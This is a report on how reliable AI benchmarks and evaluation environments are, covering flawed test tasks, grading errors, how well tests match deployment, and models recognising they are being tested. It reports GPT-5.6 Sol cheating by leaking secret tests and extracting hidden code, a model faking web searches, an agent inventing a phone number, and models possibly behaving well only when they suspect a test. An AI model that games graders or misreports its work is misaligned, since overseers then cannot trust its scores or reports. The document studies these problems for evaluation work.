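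- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the issue did not ask for. One such task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library whose developers had fixed three faults in a function with a single change. The task describes only one of the faults, but the tests check for all three. Models often made the repair that the issue described and failed anyway.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

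These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, which together are the 82 that make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

The rate for the whole benchmark could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. o3 kept passing those tasks, so probably few of them have tests that reject most correct solutions. Many could still have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit that starts from failures would not find.

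The 82 flawed tasks also do not set a strict ceiling on scores. The highest possible score would be 83.6% if no model could pass a flawed task, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

Memory is one explanation. In a Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1, which is correct. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training. Contamination can thus give a model an advantage on narrow tests, which reject working solutions that differ from the developers' own.

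The questioning described earlier produced other signs of exposure. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The questioner, GPT-5, had access to the real fix and could have revealed it, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen.

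Memory may not account for all 67 passes. A strong model can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions, and the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. It isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations from the score alone.

### Why an earlier estimate was lower

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated for Epoch AI, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved gives 10%.

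Both reviews started from failures, but OpenAI's covered more tasks and found faults in a larger share of them. At Brand and Denain's 35% rate, OpenAI's 138 tasks would have included about 48 flawed ones, or 9.7% of the benchmark. The difference between 10% and 16.4% therefore comes mainly from the larger share of inspected tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. Six engineers are likely to notice more faults than two authors would. Brand and Denain were not lenient, though, and counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions negative hours while its tests also cover negative minutes.

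Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a fault. Some researchers call it a solution leak when the text of an issue suggests a fix. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often contain suggested fixes and many projects ask for them. Tasks built from these issues realistically test whether a model can handle ordinary bug reports, but they are poor evidence that it can work out a repair by itself.

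### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its tasks are longer, and OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of those tasks are broken.

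An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents explored each project's code, ran its tests and studied why models had failed, before a researcher made the final decision. This confirmed 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The filter was therefore correct about 70% of the tasks it flagged according to the first review, and 87% according to the second.

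The reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature, which can let an incomplete patch pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests raise scores, while most of the other faults (overly strict tests, vague instructions and misleading instructions) lower them by making a correct patch more likely to fail.

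As with SWE-bench Verified, models passed tasks that they should have failed. The agents' review found 23.3% of the benchmark broken, not counting the tasks with weak tests. If no model could pass those broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 76.7%. The best actual score is 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least 26 of them.

OpenAI attributes the faults to how both benchmarks were built. The builders automatically collected issues and tests that developers had written for each other, often during a long discussion, and had never meant as self-contained exam questions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

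A developer benefits from finding that the tasks its models fail are broken, so an outside audit would also help. In this case, though, the faults also cast doubt on scores that OpenAI had published and recommended.

### Wrong verdicts in computer-use tests

A faulty task doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, so Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied individual attempts in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They sampled 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In these attempts, agents browsed the web, filled in office forms or operated a desktop computer. Two language models judged every attempt from the full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' verdicts.

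The graders rejected correct work in 16 of the failed attempts (10.7%), and another 7 (4.7%) involved a broken task. Together, 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). One task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery. In another, the agent ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors.

WebArena, which checks answers and page contents, had rejected correct work in 5 of the 23 attempts it marked as failures. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, which inspects database records, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

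If 10.7% of failures are really successes, a model that scored 40% should have scored about 46%. For a model that scored 90%, the same rate would add only about 1 point, but the rate is probably higher for such a model because it has fewer genuine failures.

The study sampled only failures, so it could not detect wrong work that the graders had accepted. Detecting that requires reviewing passes, as CAISI did in its transcript search and METR did with its maintainers. A certifier who reviews only failures will tend to conclude that scores are too low.

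### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader checks whether the answer is correct. If the answer key is wrong, the grader fails a model that solves the problem and passes one that makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

At release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the FrontierMath problems had errors in their wording, their answer key or the program that checks the answer. It later adopted a cautious estimate of 10%, though at the time it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and Epoch released a corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the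 problems had errors.

According to the change log, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. The update therefore affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. It affected 19 of the 50 hardest problems, or 38%.

Epoch had used the low error estimate to work out how many problems were beyond the models of the time. It assumed that those models could solve at most 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, as the May review suggested, the same calculation would have left no problems out of reach.

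The errors probably stayed hidden partly because nobody could solve the problems. While every model fails a problem, a wrong answer key makes no visible difference. Once strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, there is a reason to check it. Better models also help with the checking, as OpenAI notes about its own audits. Only 12 of the problems are public, so outsiders had little chance to find the errors.

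The reliability of an error rate depends on how thoroughly reviewers looked for errors. A certificate that reports an error rate should also state when the review took place, how many people examined each task and which tasks they left out.

### Finding faulty questions from the answers

Reading every question takes a lot of work. MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark, has more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab therefore use the pattern of right and wrong answers to decide which questions people should read first.

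One check for faulty questions starts with a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for each right or wrong answer. If all the questions measure the same ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do better on each question. A question on which they do worse is suspicious. Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% overall, and the grader marks only the two weakest correct on one question. The correlation between the marks on that question and the overall scores is −0.87. A wrong answer key could produce this pattern by marking the stronger models' correct answers as wrong.

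This is one of three statistics the researchers use. The other two measure whether models that answer one question correctly also tend to answer the others correctly. The method assumes that the average score summarizes ability well, and that two questions are related only through that ability.

Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest rate of faulty questions, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. This rate doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, people had already identified 88 faulty questions out of 997. Each statistic flagged many of these quickly but few more after that, and different statistics flagged different questions.

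The method can't detect a fault that affects every model equally. If all models fail a question, or all pass it, its scores are all zeros or all ones, and the correlation can't be calculated. The method would therefore miss an impossible task or a test that accepts anything. A valid question can also have a negative correlation, for instance if stronger models have picked up a bad habit that weaker ones lack.

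For questions that nearly every model gets right, the researchers ask a language model to check the question, the answer key and some sample answers. In the first 100 questions of GSM8K, people found about 30 faulty ones, nearly all with grading problems, such as a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". When OpenAI's o1 did the same check, 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty. After the researchers corrected the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second place on GSM8K.

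### Running tests on the environment itself

Before any model uses an evaluation environment, an inspector can test it the way engineers usually test a machine, by running it with inputs for which the right result is known. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) does this for office software that changes while an agent is working. In one task, the agent has to book a clinic appointment. After it reads where a session will take place, the session moves to another clinic, and the agent has to notice the change.

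An agent may fail such a task because it was careless, because the change happened too early, or because the grader compared the booking with the wrong location. EnvOS checks for the last two faults in four layers.

| Layer | What the tests check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| World | The intended record changes once, and nothing else does | The session moves before the agent has seen the old location |
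| Observation | Every page or message that shows the record agrees with it | A notice still gives the old location |
| Recovery | A good script passes, and a deficient one fails | The task is impossible after the change |
| Grader | The grader rejects damaged records and accepts sound ones | A booking at the wrong clinic passes |

A set of 389 automatic tests in 19 groups checks three exploratory environments for a clinic, a hotel and a travel desk. The environments behind the paper's main results have separate checks. A check that can't run counts as an error and blocks the environment from use.

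The recovery layer uses two scripts, which are fixed sequences of actions that need no AI. The reference policy *π*\* handles the change properly. The deficient policy *π*⁻ leaves out one step, such as looking up the location again before booking. With *E* for the environment without the change, *E′* for the environment with it, and *R* for the score on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

$$R(\pi^*, E) = R(\pi^*, E') = R(\pi^-, E) = 1, \qquad R(\pi^-, E') < 1.$$

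The reference policy's full score in *E′* proves that the task is still possible. The deficient policy must pass in *E*, because otherwise its failure in *E′* might not be due to the change. Its lower score in *E′* then shows that the grader can detect the missing step.

Evidence that a task is possible is useful when a model does badly. Claude Opus 5 failed all 16 clinic tasks when the software gave no hint of the change, but succeeded in 15 when the final page displayed the new location. A script had shown that the tasks were possible, so the 16 failures can't simply mean that the tasks were broken.

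### Why the tests are not a proof

Kadu and colleagues call their system a "bounded certifier" because passing it establishes only that the tested scripts behave as expected and that the grader handles the known kinds of damage. A real agent may do something that no script does. The team found 11 defects while developing EnvOS, some of them only when models used the environment. In one, an agent closed a notice from a page that the checking code did not recognise, so the code recorded the notice as never closed. In another, the model's provider replied that a usage limit had been reached, and the grader counted this as a failure by the model. Seven of the defects had already affected records containing a verdict on a model.

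The evidence that the exploratory environments work is weaker still. According to the paper, their tests don't establish that each change happened exactly once, and only after the agent had seen the old information.

To find out what the grading would miss, the team also tested it on deliberately damaged records of past runs. One set came from a chat with GPT-6, which was shown the rules but not the code. EnvOS accepted none of the 26 damaged records in that set as clean and accepted all 10 sound ones. A Gemini agent designed another set and wrote the program that generated it. From that set, EnvOS caught 25 of 39 damaged records, accepted 12 as clean, and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 sound ones. A simple check of the logs caught only 4 of the 39.

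The team disputes 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, so the 12 misses may not all be real. But the contrast shows how much the result depends on who designs the tests. Even 26 catches out of 26 would be compatible with a miss rate of about 11%, and the rate in the other set was 31%. A certifier should therefore get test cases from people who did not build the environment.

SWE-bench's tests already satisfy a version of the rule for scripts, since they fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix. The Pylint task's tests meet this condition but still reject correct patches. A single reference solution proves that a task is possible, but it can't show that the grader accepts other good solutions. To test for both kinds of grader error, an inspector would need several correct patches by people who had not seen the original fix, along with some plausible wrong ones. This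 takes more work than running the developers' own fix.

### When the model cheats

A grader's verdict is also hard to interpret when a model passes by exploiting a fault in the environment. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

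GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
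|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

All three figures come from the same runs, but the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI supplied those results and had the right to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review.

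Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed, in this case, all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate.

METR believes that the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat, so different wording might have changed its results. A certifier can require evaluators to decide how to treat cheating before they see the results, and to publish the alternatives, as METR did. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. A certifier could look for some loopholes in advance with a script that tries to read the hidden tests or source code, and refuse the certificate if the script succeeds.

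## How closely does a test resemble deployment?

An environment can have clean tasks, a suitable harness and an accurate grader and still poorly predict how a system will behave in deployment. Tasks in deployment may be messier, mistakes there may have consequences, or the model may realise that it is being tested. One OpenAI model recognised at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. OpenAI researchers also built tests from real conversations, and these tests were much harder to recognise. They usually predicted whether a new model would misbehave more or less often than its predecessor, but one predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21.

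### The parts of deployment fidelity

Deployment fidelity is how closely a test matches the conditions in which people will use the system, counting only the conditions that affect the result. An inspector can compare the test with the intended use part by part. Suppose a bank wants a model to repair the bank's software and knows the model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Part | In the test | At the bank |
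|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Issues that someone has already described in writing | Also vague requests, and faults that nobody has described |
| Users | One written issue and no replies | Programmers who answer questions and change their minds |
| Tools and permissions | Commands in an isolated copy of the code | Internal services, with limits on what the model may change |
| Data | Public Python code | Private code, partly in other languages |
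| Duration | One attempt within a fixed budget | Work that continues for days or weeks |
| Stakes | A bad patch costs nothing | A bad patch may stop payments |
| Human oversight | Nobody steps in | A programmer reviews each change and asks for corrections |
| Standard of success | The hidden tests pass | The bank's programmers accept the change, and it keeps working |

For tests of finished products, Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. The tasks should also fit the product's purpose. Evaluators of a medical documentation tool, for example, should have it summarize conversations between clinicians and patients, not answer multiple-choice questions. The institute also wants tests isolated from live systems, which makes realism harder because evaluators must imitate the outside services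 the product would normally contact.

### Which differences matter?

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) argues that the fidelity of a test environment depends on the claim being tested. For example, a simulator that looks lifelike but gets the forces wrong when a robot's hand touches an object could be adequate for testing whether the robot recognises a cup, but not whether it can pick one up.

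Singh and colleagues propose a fixed form for reporting results. The evaluator names the environment, assumptions, measurement procedure and scenarios, then states what the system did and how uncertain that finding is. Singh and colleagues want the assumptions in writing because readers otherwise supply the most favourable ones. The result may support a claim about deployment, but doesn't prove it. They also limit the claim to what its weakest relevant part can support.

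A simple calculation shows when a difference in tasks matters. If a share *w*<sub>*k*</sub> of the tasks is of type *k*, and the model solves a share *s*<sub>*k*</sub> of them, its score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

Suppose 80% of the test's tasks are small repairs and 20% are large changes, while the bank has equal numbers of each. A model that solves 90% of the small repairs and 40% of the large changes would score 80% on the test but solve only 65% of the bank's tasks. If it solved 90% of both types, the difference in mix would not affect its score.

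If an evaluator publishes results for each type of task, the bank can recalculate the score for its own mix. This works only if a large change at the bank is about as hard as a large change in the test, and the new score can't account for types of task that the test leaves out. A bank that only wants to choose between two models can ignore any difference between the test and its own work that would lower both models' scores equally.

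### Changing only the standard of success

METR's March 2026 study of maintainers measured the effect of one part of deployment fidelity, the standard of success. The patches came from five models in Epoch AI's earlier test runs, so the tasks, models and harness stayed the same, but success now depended on maintainers' judgment instead of the hidden tests.

Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The other two work on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the models' pass rates on those issues were close to their rates on the full benchmark. Of the 296 AI-written patches, 265 had passed the tests.

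On METR's adjusted scale, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the submissions that passed automated grading. The adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the adjustment, which is based on the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for 47 human-written patches. That acceptance rate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so an adjusted rate of 50% could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

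Maintainers might have rejected good patches over minor details, so METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written patches met this standard. The gap between the automated score and the models' success rate was still 23.8 points before any adjustment, so objections to minor details can't explain most of it.

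It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The review also differed from normal practice. Automatic checks usually run on every proposed change, but they did not work on the old versions of the code, so METR instead told maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written patches, which would have made the AI's patches look worse. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

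The study gives the bank good reason not to treat the benchmark score as the share of patches its programmers would accept. But the bank can't just subtract 24 points from the score, because its own gap could be smaller or larger. Its programmers could ask the model for corrections, which might close much of the gap, but the model's unfamiliarity with the bank's private code might widen it.

### When a model recognises the test

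Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on this. It can make a test unrepresentative even if the tasks and tools look realistic. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. A model may also behave worse in a test because it believes its actions have no consequences. In tests of ability, a model may fail on purpose or look for the answers.

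*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered the signals inside a model that correspond to awareness of being tested. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, so such awareness can affect test results in at least some models.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether an end user or a scorer would receive the output. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

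The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Needham et al. (2025) had reported values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which models use tools. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so comparing them can't show whether models improved in between.

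The models may partly be recognising writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts produced by all six, and every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Which model produced a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none. The wording of the questions also matters, since questions that work well for one model can lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08.

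In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, who had access to real ChatGPT traffic, had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations. It labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This separation is much cleaner than the one Li and colleagues found, possibly because nearly half of their real transcripts were coding sessions, which may look more like tests than ordinary chats do.

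GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it often recognized tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a study of small models, sorts the reasons models give when judging whether they are being tested into types such as formatting and memorization. As its title states, larger models rely more on context. Removing obvious formatting may therefore do less to disguise a test from larger models.

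### What models say unprompted

Evaluators can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This avoids suggesting the idea to the model, but it misses many cases in which the model can recognise a test. In tests of alignment (whether a model follows its developers' intentions), GPT-5.2 remarked on being tested in only 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, although it recognised nearly all such tests when asked. It made such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations.

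The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same comparison for a language model called Beam. Remarks about testing were about as common in its safety tests as in real use, except in a test of attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. The report warns that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

Li and colleagues ask models directly whether they are being tested and treat the result as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. A certifier could therefore ask for measurements of both prompted and spontaneous recognition, since direct questions can reveal awareness that the model doesn't mention on its own.

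### Is it the task or the surroundings?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied whether models would sabotage research on AI safety (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It used a simulated version of Claude Code in which a second model plays the user and makes up the replies from tools. A model might recognise this as a test because the replies look fake or because the task itself is suspicious, and UK AISI separated these two causes.

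To find out which, the institute summarised the tasks from its own staff's real Claude Code sessions and ran them in the simulation. It then showed each model a real session beside a simulated one and asked which was the test. The simulation was fairly convincing, since the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But the task gave the test away, because all the models tested this way picked out the simulated session more often when it involved an opportunity for sabotage.

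One weakness is that the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged its own simulated sessions. The style differences that Li and colleagues found could have biased the results in either direction.

A high-stakes task that makes a model suspect a test is hard to disguise, because models rarely meet such situations in real use. Souly and colleagues argue that the suspicion would not matter if the same tasks also came up in deployment, since the model would be suspicious there too. However, evaluators rarely know that these tasks do come up in deployment.

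The institute found no clear sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A model that suspected a test might have behaved well to avoid detection, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the models had suspected nothing.

### What a classifier can and cannot prove

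An inspector can use any classifier, including a program that looks for patterns in the text, to tell test records from deployment records. The classifier's accuracy gives a minimum for how much the two sets of records differ.

Let *P*(*A*) be the share of test records that the classifier labels as tests, and *Q*(*A*) the share of deployment records that it labels as tests by mistake. The balanced accuracy *c* is the average of its success rates on the two kinds of record:

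$$c = \frac{P(A) + [1 - Q(A)]}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(A) - Q(A) = 2c - 1.$$

The total variation distance between test and deployment is the largest such difference for any possible set of records *A*. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no records in common. The classifier has found one set with a difference of 2*c* − 1, so the distance must be at least that large:

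$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| \geq 2c - 1.$$

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that a classifier's balanced accuracy in telling test data from deployment data sets a lower bound on the distance between them. A balanced accuracy of 70% implies a distance of at least 0.4. GPT-5.2's results on OpenAI's data imply a distance of at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.94. An accuracy reliably below 50% also shows a difference, because reversing the classifier's answers would bring it above 50%.

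UK AISI's 62% accuracy requires a different formula because the models saw a real and a simulated session side by side, which gave them two chances to spot a clue. The distance is then at least the accuracy minus one half, or 0.12.

These limits assume that the inspector knows the true accuracy. With 100 records of each kind, a measured accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of about 6 points. The true accuracy could be about 64%, which lowers the minimum distance from 0.4 to about 0.27. The inspector also has to measure accuracy on records that were not used to build the classifier. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) develops limits that account for sampling error.

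Even a distance of 1 between test and deployment records doesn't show that the difference affects the result. If every test asked for a file called `solution.py` and no real user ever did, a classifier could tell the two sets of records apart perfectly. But a model that ignored the file name would behave the same in testing and deployment.

A classifier may fail to tell test from deployment even when a better one would find a large difference. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) gives the lowest possible error rate as ½ − ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A real classifier may do worse than this, so an error rate near ½ does not prove that test and deployment are alike.

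A small total variation (TV) distance between test and deployment inputs would be very useful to a certifier. If the model responds the same way to the same input, the average of any result scored from 0 to 1 can differ between test and deployment by at most the TV distance. But this guarantee requires an upper bound on the distance, and a classifier gives only a lower bound.

Serious problems can also exist when the distance is small. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, the model always responds to them harmfully, and the records are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.01, and the best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, which is easy to mistake for chance. The test would find no harmful responses, but a million real requests would produce 10,000 of them.

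### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make the test resemble deployment from the start. They took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. They used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how often the new model would show it in deployment. After the model's release, they ran the same checks on real traffic to test the forecast.

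The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The simulated conversations were about as hard for GPT-5.2 to recognise as the real ones. In the simulations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic.

The forecasts were good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared them with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Across three model releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in 7.

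The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on average. The researchers revised these forecasts after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the results.

The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

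To find the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. These had the right users and topics, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. A test can therefore use real tasks from real users and still give badly wrong forecasts because its software behaves differently from the software in deployment.

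Realistic tests are harder to build for models that edit files or contact other services. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so a second model simulates the tools' replies. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a GPT-5.4 classifier compared real and simulated endings to the same session. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool replies, and permission to read from some network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the classifier may have missed differences that matter.

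The method also has gaps in coverage. The ChatGPT data left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and developers using OpenAI's API. Simulations can miss rare failures too. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's data, but they can use public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. An independent certifier could therefore roughly estimate how often common kinds of misbehaviour would occur in a chat product. If the developer also published the rates observed after release, the certifier could measure the error in the environment's earlier forecasts and allow for similar error in the next forecast.

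### Open-world evaluations

Evaluators can avoid much of the simulation by giving a system a real task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, complicated task, usually in a setting with real users or services. Evaluators run one or a few such tasks and study the logs closely. They may step in when something unrelated to the tested ability, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the system. The category is loose enough to include a sandboxed experiment in which Claude models wrote a compiler.

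Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it 10 days later. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking the status of Apple's review.

People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it already had. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form. A grader that checked only whether the app was published would have missed this.

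The trial included things that ordinary coding benchmarks leave out, such as accounts, forms and an outside reviewer. But a real-world standard of success can still be weak, as when Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was in an evaluation. They argue that this awareness mainly threatens tests of alignment, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. This argument is convincing when the agent succeeds, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the agent might have failed on purpose. Knowing about the evaluation may also have influenced how the agent worked. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up a phone number.

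Realistic tests are harder to repeat. Apple may change its rules or its reviewers, and a later agent may find an account of the first trial online. Results may also vary more between runs of the same agent than between two agents, so a few trials aren't enough to rank the agents. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the system did by itself.

A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that succeeds one time in 20 has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so the 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate after one success is 5%. Three successes in three independent attempts would raise it to only 37%. One success may be enough to warn app stores that automated submissions are possible, but a company needs many more trials before relying on such an agent.

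Evaluators cannot keep Apple's review process fixed for an inspection. But a certifier could check how they ran the trial, including whether they defined success beforehand, recorded every intervention and published the complete logs, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

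## Which schemes already rate AI evaluations, and what do their ratings mean?

Several groups already rate AI benchmarks or advise evaluators on how to run them. Of seven such schemes, four give numerical scores, one attaches a one-word label, one flags missing information, and one offers advice without a rating. None grades a benchmark separately for each claim people might base on it, and none of the ratings has an expiry date. Most raters read what a benchmark's developers have published and do not run the environment. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist does report experiments, and it found that a model could score 100% on one benchmark without completing any task.

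The schemes follow growing criticism of AI benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the weaknesses of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They describe the review as the first step towards a framework for trustworthy benchmarks.

### Rating what developers publish

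*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices drawn from research papers and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The practices cover four stages of a benchmark's life. At the design stage, for example, developers should define the ability they want to test and state what score random guessing would get. At the implementation stage, they should supply a script that reproduces their published results. Their documentation should discuss the benchmark's limitations, and maintenance should include a way for users to report problems.

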